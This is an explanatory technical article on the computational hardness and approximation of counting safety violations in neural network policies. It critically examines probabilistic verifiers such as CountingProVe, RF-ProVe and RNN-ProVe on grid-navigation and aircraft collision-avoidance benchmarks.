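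If the horizon is unlimited and the hidden state has finite precision, counting takes little more memory than deciding. Reachability is then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can go through the hidden states one at a time, decide whether each is reachable, and count the reachable ones that violate the property. This needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

### Networks with a single input

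The exact volume of a polytope can be computed in polynomial time if the dimension is fixed, according to the entry *Volume* in an online list of polytope problems. However, the violating set may still be unmanageable for a policy with only a few hidden neurons, because in a deep network it can consist of exponentially many pieces even in one dimension.

In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study ReLU networks with a single input x between 0 and 1. They store a whole truth assignment in x as base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so n variables give 2ⁿ possible encodings. A network with only three neurons per layer reads the digits in order and moves each to the end, which restores x before the next clause.

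A second number, p, records which clauses fail. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with ¾ + p/4, which puts a 3 in front of the existing base-4 digits. When it finds the clause's first true literal, it subtracts ¾, which turns that 3 into a 0. At the end, p has a 3 for every failed clause and a 0 for every other clause, and a final group of layers counts the 3s.

One of the paper's examples is the formula (X1 ∨ ¬X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2), which is true when both variables have the same value. If X1 is true and X2 is false, the encoding is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The second clause is false and p ends at 3/4, so the output is 1. Of the four encodings, only 5/16 (both variables true) and 15/16 (both false) give an output of 0.

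The number of encodings with output zero equals the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these encodings is therefore #P-complete at width 3, provided that inputs are restricted to encodings. Bournez and colleagues also prove that deciding whether more than half of the encodings give zero is hard. This problem is complete for PP, the class that contains the yes/no counterparts of #P problems.

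The paper leaves open whether counting is equally hard when x can be any number in [0, 1]. To extend its NP-completeness result to all such inputs, it adds an error term that is zero at the encodings, and a filter that converts nearby inputs to valid encodings. This takes a fourth neuron per layer. The construction works for deciding whether a zero exists, but it can make the count wrong because the error term is also zero at some points that aren't encodings. For two variables, the error term has eight zeros, and only four are encodings. Two of the others lie just below ¼, and the filter turns both into 5/16, the encoding of "true, true". If that assignment satisfies the formula, it therefore produces three zeros instead of one.

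Bournez and colleagues write that extending the result would require a filter that never sends two inputs to the same encoding. At width 4, a small change to the formula seems to be enough, although it isn't in their paper. The change adds one more variable, placed last, and a clause requiring it to be false. Each unwanted zero of the error term lies close to an encoding with too few digits. The filter fills in the missing digits with 1s, which mean "true", so the new clause fails at these zeros.

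The paper's error bounds imply that the output at such a point is at least 15/16, so the point is no longer a zero. Only the satisfying assignments remain as zeros, which makes counting the zeros in [0, 1] #P-hard at width 4. The question is still open at width 3.

The same construction makes the total length of the violating set hard to compute. If any output up to ½ counts as a violation, each zero widens into a short interval, and all these intervals have the same known length. Dividing the total length by the length of one interval gives the number of satisfying assignments. Computing the exact volume can therefore be #P-hard even when the hidden state is a single number, if the layers that turn it into an action are deep enough.

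### Counting by splitting the input space

Despite these worst-case results, an exact algorithm might still work on the networks people use. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter repeatedly halves the input box until every piece is entirely safe or entirely violating. It can use any sound and complete verifier, but with an incomplete one the total may be too high.

Marzari and colleagues tested the counter on small networks with random weights. It took 234, 196 and 210 minutes on three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. On three networks with five inputs and one with ten, it had not finished after 24 hours. It also reached the 24-hour limit on all 34 networks they tested from the aircraft system ACAS Xu, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

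The number of inputs matters so much because the boundary between safe and violating inputs can pass through far more grid cells as inputs are added. A piece that contains part of the boundary usually has to be cut repeatedly, down to the grid spacing. With two inputs and a spacing of 0.001, the square has about a million cells, but a straight line passes through at most about 2,000 of them. With five inputs, the boundary is four-dimensional and can pass through around 1,000⁴ = 10¹² cells. At a thousand cells per second, checking them would take more than 30 years.

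Checking whether a network has any violations takes far less computation than counting them. For three of the ACAS Xu networks that the counter failed to finish, the verifier α-β-CROWN found a violating input in about eight seconds each. If a network has no violations, the exact count needs only one call to a verifier, but even that call can be too slow. For the ACAS Xu network numbered 3.3, α-β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that there are no violations, while the counter, which used an older verifier called BaB, ran for 24 hours without reaching that answer.

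## What accuracy can an approximation offer, and at what cost?

About a thousand random tests can estimate a violation rate to within five percentage points, even when the exact rate is #P-hard to compute. The same tests are nearly useless for estimating a rate of one in a million. The guarantee an approximation can offer depends on whether the permitted error is additive (a fixed margin around the true value) or relative (a margin proportional to the true value).

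### Sampling with a fixed margin

Suppose a tester draws N points independently from a stated set, runs the network on each one and finds that a fraction p̂ cause violations. If the true violation rate over that set is p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

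Marzari and Marchesini use this formula to choose sample sizes for RNN-ProVe. A margin of five percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) requires 1,060 samples. A margin of one percentage point requires 26,492, because dividing ε by five multiplies N by 25. Raising the confidence adds far fewer samples. At ε = 0.05, 4,284 samples reduce δ to one in a billion.

The formula doesn't include the number of neurons because each test has a yes/no result, like a toss of a biased coin, and the number of tosses needed doesn't depend on what makes the coin biased. Each test takes longer on a larger network, but no more tests are needed. By contrast, estimating a network's smallest margin is NP-hard, even if a large additive error is allowed, because a single input can determine that margin.

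The formula assumes that the tester can draw samples from the chosen set. This is easy for the box H, and also for the probability over histories if a simulator of the environment is available. The tester runs episodes and records what the agent does only the first time it reaches the cell in each episode, so that the samples are independent. If the agent reaches the cell in 1% of episodes, 1,060 arrivals take about 106,000 episodes.

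Sampling uniformly from the feasible set H* is harder. Given a test for feasibility, one could draw points from H and discard the infeasible ones, but the number of draws would then depend on the number of neurons. If the feasible region covers half the range of each of 12 neurons, it fills 1/4,096 of H, so 1,060 feasible samples take about 4.3 million draws. With 64 neurons, they would take about 2 × 10²² draws. If H* has zero volume, this method almost surely never finds a feasible point.

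Additive estimates don't conflict with the #P-hardness of exact volume, because they are too coarse to recover the count. In the cube construction, each satisfying assignment of a formula with n variables adds 3^(−n) to the violating volume. With 20 variables, the total volume is at most 0.03% of the box, even if every assignment satisfies the formula, so an estimate with a margin of five percentage points is useless for determining the count. Recovering the exact count would require a margin ε below half of 3^(−n), and the sample size would then grow as 9ⁿ, making sampling slower than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

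### Rare violations

To show that a violation rate is below one in a million, one could set ε = 10⁻⁶ in Hoeffding's formula, which then asks for about 2.6 trillion samples at 99% confidence. Far fewer are enough if all of them are clean, meaning that none causes a violation. If the true rate is r or higher, the chance that N independent samples are all clean is at most (1 − r)^N. This is at most δ when

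N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r) ≈ ln(1/δ) / r.

For r = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, about 4.6 million samples without a violation suffice. Hoeffding's formula requires 575,000 times as many because it must hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where sample results vary most. Random testing needs on the order of 1/r samples to detect a rate r, but the additional factor comes from Marzari and Marchesini's choice of inequality. They attribute the difficulty of estimating very rare violations to the inherent complexity of the counting problem.

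Even a network that comfortably meets the requirement can easily fail the clean-sample test. If its true violation rate is one in ten million, the chance that all 4.6 million samples are clean is only 63%. A tester who wants to allow one violation must decide this in advance and draw about 6.6 million samples.

No number of clean samples proves that a network has no violations, because for any sample size, some positive violation rate is low enough to go undetected almost every time. For example, a network with a violation rate of one in a billion has a 99.5% chance of producing 4.6 million clean samples. Any violation that sampling finds is therefore certain, but the upper limit it gives on the violation rate is only probable.

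The exception is a finite set that can be tested completely. If H* contains M known states, testing each one gives the exact violation rate. Random testing would need about 4.6 × M samples without a violation to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1/M, and hence zero. Marzari and Marchesini also recommend direct enumeration for very small problems.

Tests without failures also limit the failure rate only for the situations they sample. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 feedforward agents to cross a grid with randomly placed obstacles, and tested each for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions. None collided. If the episodes are independent, this shows with 99% confidence that a given agent collides in fewer than 0.92% of episodes. Treating each action as an independent sample would lower the limit to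 one collision in 26,000 actions, but actions within an episode depend on each other.

A formal verification tool nevertheless found violating inputs for every agent, covering between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input domain on average. Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification finds violations that random sampling misses, but the test and verification rates are for different sets of inputs. Even at 0.05%, a uniform sample of 120,000 points from the input domain would contain about 60 violating inputs. The test episodes missed such inputs because their inputs came from the agents' own behaviour, which seldom or never led to those parts of the domain. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents close to known violating inputs, the agents collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs.

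### Why relative error is harder

An estimate V of a count or volume C has relative error at most ε if

C/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ (1 + ε)C.

Sampling can estimate the violation rate p to within a relative error ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when violations are common. By the Chernoff bound, about 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) samples are enough. For a violation rate of one in a million, a relative error of 10% and 99% confidence, that is 1.6 billion samples. A tester who doesn't know p can keep sampling until they find a set number of violations, but if p is zero, the sampling never ends.

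Other algorithms may be faster than sampling, but probably none is fast on every network. By the inequality, V is zero exactly when the true value is zero, so a relative estimate distinguishes an empty violating set from a tiny one, even if it may be wrong by a factor of a million. In the cube construction, the violating volume is zero if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 3^(−n) otherwise, so an efficient randomised algorithm for relative error would solve 3-SAT with high probability.

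The algorithm could even find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each choice that the remaining formula is still satisfiable. Because it can check the final assignment directly, it would never wrongly report that a formula is satisfiable. This would place 3-SAT in RP, the class of yes/no problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Consequently, as Baluta and colleagues state for binarized networks, no efficient scheme of this kind exists unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

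The same argument applies to feasible hidden states. In the recurrent network that stores n input bits in n neurons, the share of feasible states that cause violations is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. This share is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so approximating it to within any constant factor is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

### The exception for convex regions

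A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In 1991, Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan published a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex region with small relative error, even though the exact volume is #P-hard to compute. The algorithm needs a small ball inside the region, a large ball around it, and a test for whether a given point lies in the region.

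It begins with the small ball and enlarges it in stages, keeping only the part inside the region, until it has covered the whole region. Each stage at most doubles the volume, so the previous stage's volume is always at least half of the new one, and random sampling can estimate this fraction accurately. Dividing the known volume of the first ball by all these fractions gives the total volume. To draw the samples, the algorithm takes a random walk through the region. Because the region is convex, the walk doesn't get stuck in one part, as it would if the region were made up of separate cubes.

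This covers a box cut by a single plane. It also covers the violating inputs within each activation pattern of a ReLU network, which form a polytope because the network is linear there. The patterns divide the input space, so one can estimate each polytope's volume separately and add the estimates without increasing the relative error. But k neurons can produce 2^k patterns, and the 3-SAT argument rules out a general shortcut for finding the few that contain violations.

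### Halving the solutions at random

A SAT solver can find violations that random sampling would almost never hit. An NP oracle is an idealised version of such a solver, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. A theorem usually credited to Larry Stockmeyer (1983) shows that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can approximate every #P count with small relative error. Exact counting is thought to be much harder.

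The program ApproxMC estimates the number of solutions by adding random XOR constraints, each of which roughly halves the set of solutions, until few enough remain to list (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*). Each constraint requires the number of true variables in a random subset to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n · 2^m.

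Bollig's example formula has ten satisfying assignments. Requiring an even number of true variables among X1 and X2 leaves five of them, so the estimate is 5 × 2 = 10. Requiring X2 to be true leaves six, so the estimate is 6 × 2 = 12.

Each solution survives m constraints with probability 2^(−m), so the expected number of survivors is the true count divided by 2^m. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, so the variance of the number of survivors is no larger than its mean. If the mean is 100, then by Chebyshev's inequality the number falls outside the range from 50 to 150 at most 4% of the time. This holds whether the original count was a thousand or 2^80, since a larger count only requires more constraints. Repeating the procedure and taking the median estimate raises the confidence.

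Baluta and colleagues apply this method to binarized networks in their tool NPAQ. Because the weights are 1 or −1, each neuron can be written as a simple rule, such as "on exactly when at least two of these three inputs are 1". Translating these rules into clauses introduces auxiliary variables. If an auxiliary variable could be either true or false for the same input, an ordinary count would include that input twice, so NPAQ counts only distinct assignments to the input variables. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with up to 51,410 parameters. Its running time did not depend on the number of violations.

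Yang and colleagues give the neurons' rules directly to the solver and have the counting program produce a certificate for every count. The certificate records the number of XOR constraints and the solutions that remained under them. A separate checker confirms those solutions and has the solver prove that no others exist, and a formally verified program validates each proof. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, they obtained certified counts for 86% of queries, compared with 4% for the earlier clause-based approach. They used loose settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so for a true count of 1,000, the estimate should fall between 556 and 1,800 in at least 80% of runs. Passing the checks guarantees that the program carried out the algorithm correctly, but an unlucky choice of constraints can still give an estimate outside this range.

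Marzari and colleagues point out that binarizing an ordinary network doesn't generally preserve its violating inputs, so these tools cannot simply replace the network with a binarized one.

Neither paper deals with recurrent networks, but the method extends to them in principle. Suppose the hidden state has finite precision, the horizon is written in unary, and a model of the environment lets us check whether a history is real. A solver can then search for a hidden state together with a history that leads to it. If the XOR constraints apply only to the bits of the hidden state, and the solver lists distinct states, each state counts once, however many histories produce it. This gives relative estimates of both |Γ| and |H*|, and therefore of the share of feasible states that cause violations. In practice, the solver would have to handle a formula that describes T copies of the network.

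### CountingProVe

For networks with continuous inputs, Marzari and colleagues replace the XOR constraints with cuts through the input box. Their algorithm, CountingProVe, samples violating points, finds their median along one coordinate and cuts the box there, so that roughly half the violations should lie on each side. It tosses a coin to choose which half to keep. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact counter. If the counter finds c violating points in it and the original grid has A points, the estimate of the violation rate is

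2^(s−β) · c / A

where β > 0 is a safety factor that lowers the estimate slightly.

Each violating point survives all s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), wherever the cuts fall. The expected value of c is therefore the total number of violating points divided by 2^s, and the expected estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and keeps the smallest estimate. The smallest estimate is too high only if all t estimates are, so it is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

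The medians affect only how tight the bound is. If a single cut put all the violations on one side, the estimate would be either about twice the true rate or zero. After many repetitions, the smallest estimate would almost certainly be zero, a correct but useless lower bound.

Running the algorithm on the safe inputs gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and subtracting this from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues give the interval between the lower and upper bounds on the violation rate a confidence of 1 − 2^(−βt), but either bound can fail, so the guaranteed confidence is only 1 − 2 · 2^(−βt). With their settings of β = 0.02 and t = 350, each bound holds with probability 99.2% and the interval with 98.4%, slightly less than the stated 99%. Increasing t to 383 would raise the interval's guaranteed confidence to 99%.

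A smaller β gives a narrower interval but takes more repetitions. On a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, β = 1.5 and t = 5 gave an interval from 19.4% to 84.4% in 32 seconds, while β = 0.02 and t = 350 gave 54.1% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. The first interval is wide mainly because multiplying by 2^(−1.5), about 0.35, lowers 55% to 19%.

On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where exact counting had not finished after 24 hours, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals that were 2.83 percentage points wide on average. For network 2.7, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%. But Hoeffding's formula gives an interval just as wide, with 99% confidence, from about 13,000 random inputs, which a computer can test in less than a second on networks this small. CountingProVe uses a sample size of three million to find each median, and plain sampling with that many inputs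 would give a margin of about 0.1 percentage points on either side.

The random cuts could in principle do better than plain sampling when violations are very rare, because the exact counter can find violations that sampling misses. In practice, the algorithm needs sampled violations to place its cuts well. Corsi and colleagues report that its estimates are poor when the violation rate is about 1% or less, and they switched to an exact tool in those cases. The upper bound is also loose when the violation rate is near zero. Marzari and colleagues ran CountingProVe on five ACAS Xu networks that had no violations of one property, and after about three and a half hours each, the upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%. Even with perfectly balanced cuts, multiplying by 2^(−0.02) reduces a safe rate of 100% to 98.6%, so the upper bound on the violation rate averages at least 1.4%.

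### Mapping the violating region

An engineer who wants to repair a policy needs to know where the violations are as well as how common they are. The preimage of a given kind of output is the set of all inputs that lead to it, and several tools approximate this set with a list of boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) compares an exact method, a sound one called PREMAP and the paper's own probabilistic method, RF-ProVe. Every point in PREMAP's boxes is certain to belong to the preimage, but the fraction of the preimage they cover is only a sampling estimate. RF-ProVe's boxes may also contain a small proportion of points outside the preimage.

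RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many small decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and a box becomes a candidate if all the labelled points in it belong to the preimage. RF-ProVe then draws n new points from each candidate and keeps the box only if all of them are in the preimage. This is the clean-sample test, except that points outside the preimage now count as failures. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box lies in the preimage requires n to be at least ln 0.001 / ln 0.995, which rounds up to 1,379 points.

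On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the exact method took 6,352 seconds and returned 131 pieces. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 boxes in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe covered 90.5% with 15 boxes in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On Dubinsrejoin, a harder control task, PREMAP covered 78.7% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds. RF-ProVe covered 90.1% with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, with an error of 0.3%, compared with 3.4% without the new test points.

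The published guarantee for RF-ProVe has three gaps:

- The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. With 32,000 candidates, the largest number that the paper considers, up to 32 bad boxes could pass the test on average. Dividing δ by the number of candidates fixes this and raises n from 1,379 to 3,448.
- RF-ProVe accepts a box without new samples if it already contains n training points from the preimage. But the tree chose that box because its training points were all of one kind, so they are not an independent test. Every box needs new samples.
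- The boxes may overlap. In five dimensions, ten boxes could share the same correct core while each adds a thin wrong layer on a different side. If 0.5% of each box is wrong, almost 5% of their union is. Sampling the union directly would measure the overall error.

The number of samples needed to map a region, unlike the number needed to measure its size, also depends on the number of dimensions. The theorem about RF-ProVe's coverage requires enough training points to place about n of them in every small cell of the input space. With the paper's tree depth of 5, a cell is 1/32 as wide as the whole range in each dimension. Five dimensions then have about 34 million cells, and the theorem requires more than 46 billion training points. The experiments used 20,000, so their coverage figures come from sampling and are not guaranteed by the theorem. Rare violations are a problem here too. If violations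 occur at a rate of one in a million, 20,000 random inputs have a 98% chance of containing none, which would leave the trees without any examples of violations to learn from.

A probabilistic map can still be useful when a later step checks it. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network to mark the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. They use decision trees in the style of RF-ProVe to find regions where the network is wrong, draw states from those regions, check exactly whether each state is an error, and retrain the network on the errors. Because of this check, an inaccurate region wastes some samples but doesn't corrupt the training. When the search stops finding errors, a mixed-integer solver either proves that none remain, finds one that the search missed, or reaches no answer.

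## How does RNN-ProVe estimate the share of hidden states that cause violations?

Random sampling estimates a recurrent policy's violation rate well if the points can be drawn from H*, the set of feasible hidden states. There is no formula for drawing from H*, so Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, uses a trained classifier. It draws points from the whole box H, discards those that the classifier labels infeasible, and runs the policy on the rest.

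### Recording hidden states

During training, RNN-ProVe records pairs (s, h), where s is the state of the environment and h is the policy's hidden state. In the navigation task the obstacles never move, so s is the agent's cell in the grid. The agent reaches the same cell many times and by many routes. It sees only the neighbouring cells and is not given s, but RNN-ProVe can use s because verification happens before deployment, when the simulator is still available.

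The method needs s because the same observation can occur in several places. For example, an agent that sees an obstacle on its right and free cells elsewhere may be in the second row or the seventh, and a hidden state that is possible in one place may be impossible in the other.

During training, the agent explores by varying its actions, so it takes detours and makes mistakes. Marzari and Marchesini see this as an advantage because the records contain poor routes as well as good ones, all of which the agent really took. But exploration also affects what counts as feasible, so RNN-ProVe effectively evaluates how the trained policy would act after routes that it would take only if something disturbed it, such as a failed move or a noisy sensor.

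Recording during training raises another problem, because a hidden state depends on the network's weights as well as on the history, and training keeps changing the weights. The same ten moves therefore give one vector early in training and another at the end, and the early vector may be infeasible for the final policy. Marzari and Marchesini don't say whether they recomputed the recorded vectors. Doing so would take little computation, since their training algorithm already stores 1,000 episodes. Replaying those through the final network would give hidden states that it can produce.

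### Training the feasibility classifier

The classifier is a small feedforward network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It takes a pair (s, h) and returns 1 if the agent could plausibly have hidden state h in s, and 0 otherwise. Marzari and Marchesini train it for 1,000 epochs on 80% of the examples. Its accuracy on the other 20% is between 98.36% and 99.99%, depending on the task.

The justification for this approach is the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network is large enough, or that training will find the right weights.

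A classifier also needs infeasible examples to learn what to reject, but the recorded pairs are all feasible. Marzari and Marchesini don't explain where the infeasible examples came from. They probably weren't random points in H, because the classifier accepted 12.7% of random points in the verification runs on the 4×4 grid. If half of the held-out examples on that grid had been random points, an accuracy of 99.97% would mean that the classifier accepted at most 0.06% of them.

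The infeasible examples may instead have been real hidden states paired with the wrong cell. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to tell cells apart, but its training data include only vectors that some history produces. Its output for any other vector would be hard to predict, and nearly all random points in H are vectors that no history produces.

### Sampling, filtering and counting

To verify a policy in a cell, RNN-ProVe first looks up the observation o that the agent receives there. It then draws many candidate vectors uniformly from H. For a GRU that starts from zero, H can be the box in which every entry lies between −1 and 1, because each update averages the old entry with a new value in that range.

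The classifier examines every candidate together with s, and RNN-ProVe keeps the accepted ones. It runs the policy on each of these with the observation o and checks the sign of the margin f(h, o). The estimate is

p̂ = (accepted candidates with f(h, o) ≤ 0) / (all accepted candidates).

On the 4×4 grid, for example, the classifier accepted 127,359 of a million candidates. The reported rate of 1.42% means that the policy chose a forbidden action for about 1,800 of them. This rate is a share of the region that the classifier accepts, because the 872,641 rejected candidates don't enter the calculation. As a share of H, it would be 0.18%.

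Marzari and Marchesini write that their rates cover actions that "eventually" lead to a collision. But the procedure checks only the next action, so it misses a move into a dead end where the agent collides two steps later.

In the earlier example with h_1 = x and h_2 = 1 − x, where the requirement is h_1 + h_2 > 0.5, uniform sampling from the unit square gives a violation rate of 12.5%, all of it spurious. If a classifier accepts only points where h_1 + h_2 is within 0.1 of the correct value, 1, it keeps 19% of the square. None of these points violates the requirement, so the estimate is correctly zero.

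The estimate depends on how tightly the classifier fits the feasible states. If it accepts sums within 0.6 of the correct value, it keeps 84% of the square, including a strip where the sum lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The states in that strip count as violations, so the estimate is 5.4%, although no feasible state causes a violation. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

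### The tasks

Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on five tasks and trained ten policies for each. Three of the tasks are versions of the grid navigation task at sizes 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16, with 4, 8 and 12 GRU neurons. The policies learned by deep recurrent Q-learning, in which a recurrent network predicts the long-term reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. A violation is a move into an obstacle.

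In the other two tasks, two agents push a large box to a goal. One task uses a 10×10 grid and 16 GRU neurons, and the other uses a 20×20 grid and 32 GRU neurons. Each agent sees only the cell directly in front of it. It can step in any direction, push, or choose a longer action that takes it to the box. An agent commits a violation if it stands in front of the box and doesn't push. Each agent has its own classifier.

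For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini ran the same policies on random points from H without a filter. They also built a baseline that uses POPQORN's linear bounds to compute the violating volume within the feasible region instead of sampling it. The baseline uses RNN-ProVe's classifier to recognise feasible states. On the 4×4 grid, they also ran this baseline with an exact feasibility oracle, a test that is always correct.

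### The estimates

The table shows results for the larger of two sample sizes, which the paper lists as a million candidates. The last column gives the estimate's margin of error ε at 99% confidence under the paper's theorem.

| Task | GRU neurons | Unfiltered sampling | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% (exact oracle), 1.43% (classifier) | 1.42% | 1.0 |
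| Navigation 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% (classifier) | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing 10×10 | 16 | not run | not run | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing 20×20 | 32 | not run | not run | 1.73% | 2.12 |

The filter makes the largest difference on the 4×4 grid, where it lowers the estimate by a factor of 17. The published counts also imply that about 27% of the rejected points violate the requirement. If one of the four moves leads into an obstacle, an agent that picks moves at random violates the requirement 25% of the time, so these policies seem to do no better than chance on most infeasible hidden states.

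On the 16×16 grid, the rejected points violate the requirement only about 5.5% of the time. The larger policies may rely more on the current observation and less on memory, in which case a meaningless hidden state would do little harm. The average may also include more cells with no obstacle nearby, but this can't be checked because Marzari and Marchesini don't list the cells they tested.

The rate of about 13% on the 8×8 grid is the most striking result, because the same policies earned high rewards in training. A map of the grid shows the violations concentrated in particular cells near obstacles. Marzari and Marchesini conclude that average reward doesn't reveal such weaknesses, which is plausible because average reward mostly reflects the routes an agent usually takes. The estimate gives every part of the accepted region equal weight, including parts the trained agent may never visit,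 so 13% isn't the agent's collision rate.

### What the baselines test

Only the 4×4 grid provides a check on the classifier. Replacing the exact oracle with the classifier lowers the baseline's result from 1.44% to 1.43%, and replacing the volume calculation with sampling lowers it to 1.42%. Marzari and Marchesini infer that the recorded histories cover most of the feasible ones.

How much this agreement shows depends on how the exact oracle works, which the paper doesn't describe. Since the feasible states have no volume, the oracle must have either counted them one by one or measured a region around them. If it counted them, the agreement is impressive, because the violating share of the feasible states then matches the violating share of the much larger region that the classifier accepts. If it measured a region, the result depends on how that region was chosen.

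An average can also hide errors that cancel out. The classifier might accept too many violating vectors in one cell and too few in another. Comparing the two oracles cell by cell would be a stricter test.

On the 8×8 grid, both methods use the learned classifier, so they would still agree if it accepted the wrong region. The comparison therefore tests only whether sampling matches the volume calculation. The two results differ by 0.36 percentage points, which is well within the stated margin but more than the gap of about 0.1 that chance alone would typically produce with 110,293 accepted points. The volume calculation may account for the rest, because linear bounds only approximate a GRU and the result depends on how finely the baseline divides the box.

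The 16×16 grid and both box-pushing tasks have no reference value. Their stated margins are also larger than the estimates, so even if the guarantee holds as published, it doesn't rule out a true rate of zero. For the 16×16 grid, it allows any rate up to 3.4%. Much of that margin comes from the classifier, whose error rate of 1.64% on held-out examples is twice the violation rate that Marzari and Marchesini report.

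### How much of the box does the classifier accept?

In the published counts, the classifier accepts 12.7% of the candidates with four neurons, 11.0% with eight and 12.7% with twelve. In the smaller box-pushing runs, the share rises to 20% with 16 neurons and 32% with 32. If H* is a thin set inside H, these shares suggest that the classifier fits it loosely, because a region that fits closely around H* should take up a rapidly shrinking share of the box as the number of neurons grows.

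If the accepted region were a box, it would have to cover 60% of each neuron's range to fill 12.7% of H with four neurons. With twelve neurons it would have to cover 84%, and with 32 neurons it would have to cover 97% to fill 32% of H. The real region probably has a more complicated shape, but on the larger networks it can't be a thin layer around a thin set. The estimates for those tasks may therefore include many hidden states that no history produces, as in the example with the loose classifier, and the true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate.

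The counts for box pushing are also inconsistent. Drawing ten times as many candidates yields about ten times as many accepted ones in navigation, but only about twice as many in box pushing, where the number rises from 20,320 to 41,061 on the smaller grid and from 32,413 to 65,027 on the larger. The runs listed with a million candidates may have used only about 200,000. Such an error wouldn't bias the estimates or affect the stated margins, which depend on how many candidates the classifier accepted.

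### Running time

With a million candidates, RNN-ProVe took 0.027 seconds on the 4×4 grid and 0.021 seconds on the 8×8 grid. The baseline took 223 seconds on the 4×4 grid with the exact oracle, 216 seconds with the classifier, and 1,051 seconds on the 8×8 grid. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds on box pushing.

Marzari and Marchesini don't define what these times include, but they can't include training, because 1,000 epochs can't run in 27 milliseconds. Leaving out the policy's training is reasonable, since the policy has to exist before anyone can verify it. Leaving out the classifier's training doesn't distort the comparison with the baseline that uses the same classifier, but it understates the time an engineer would need to verify a new policy. One classifier is used for the whole grid, so its training time is spread over all the cells.

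RNN-ProVe is fast because it uses sampling. Running the policy on a million unfiltered points took 0.024 seconds, about as long as RNN-ProVe took. The baseline is slow because it computes a volume without random error.

The experiments don't compare RNN-ProVe with the simpler method of running the final policy directly on the recorded hidden states. If the final network produced those states, they are all feasible, so no classifier is needed. An engineer could count each distinct state once, or count repeated states as often as they occur.

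The classifier could still be useful if it recognised feasible states that are missing from the records. One could test this by leaving some routes out of the training data and checking whether the classifier accepts the hidden states those routes produce and rejects nearby vectors that no route produces. The paper's accuracy figures come from a random 20% of the examples, so nearly identical histories may be in both the training and test data.

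### Stated limits and later work

RNN-ProVe requires discrete environment states, actions and observations. Marzari and Marchesini suggest extending it to continuous ones by either dividing their ranges into finitely many intervals or replacing the classifier with an over-approximation of the reachable hidden states. The over-approximation would bring back the spurious states that the classifier is meant to remove.

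They also expect the method to be less useful for very rare violations and for very small problems, where one could check every history instead. The 4×4 grid may be such a problem, since it has an exact oracle. They acknowledge that the results depend on how well training covered the feasible histories and how accurate the classifier is.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper in May 2026, according to *news 2026* (2026), a page on Marzari's website. It also accepted Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini's *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) at the same time. The survey lists recurrent policies among the open challenges, including how to characterise feasible histories without enumerating them or over-approximating too much. It doesn't mention RNN-ProVe, which was designed to do that. Since the two papers appeared together,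 the omission probably reflects when the survey was written rather than a change of mind. Another open question in the survey is when checking each agent separately is enough to make a whole team safe, which the box-pushing experiments don't show.

The paper doesn't link to any code for RNN-ProVe, which makes independent testing harder. In late 2025, Marzari's public collection of probabilistic verifiers, *ProbVerNet*, contained only tools for feedforward networks.

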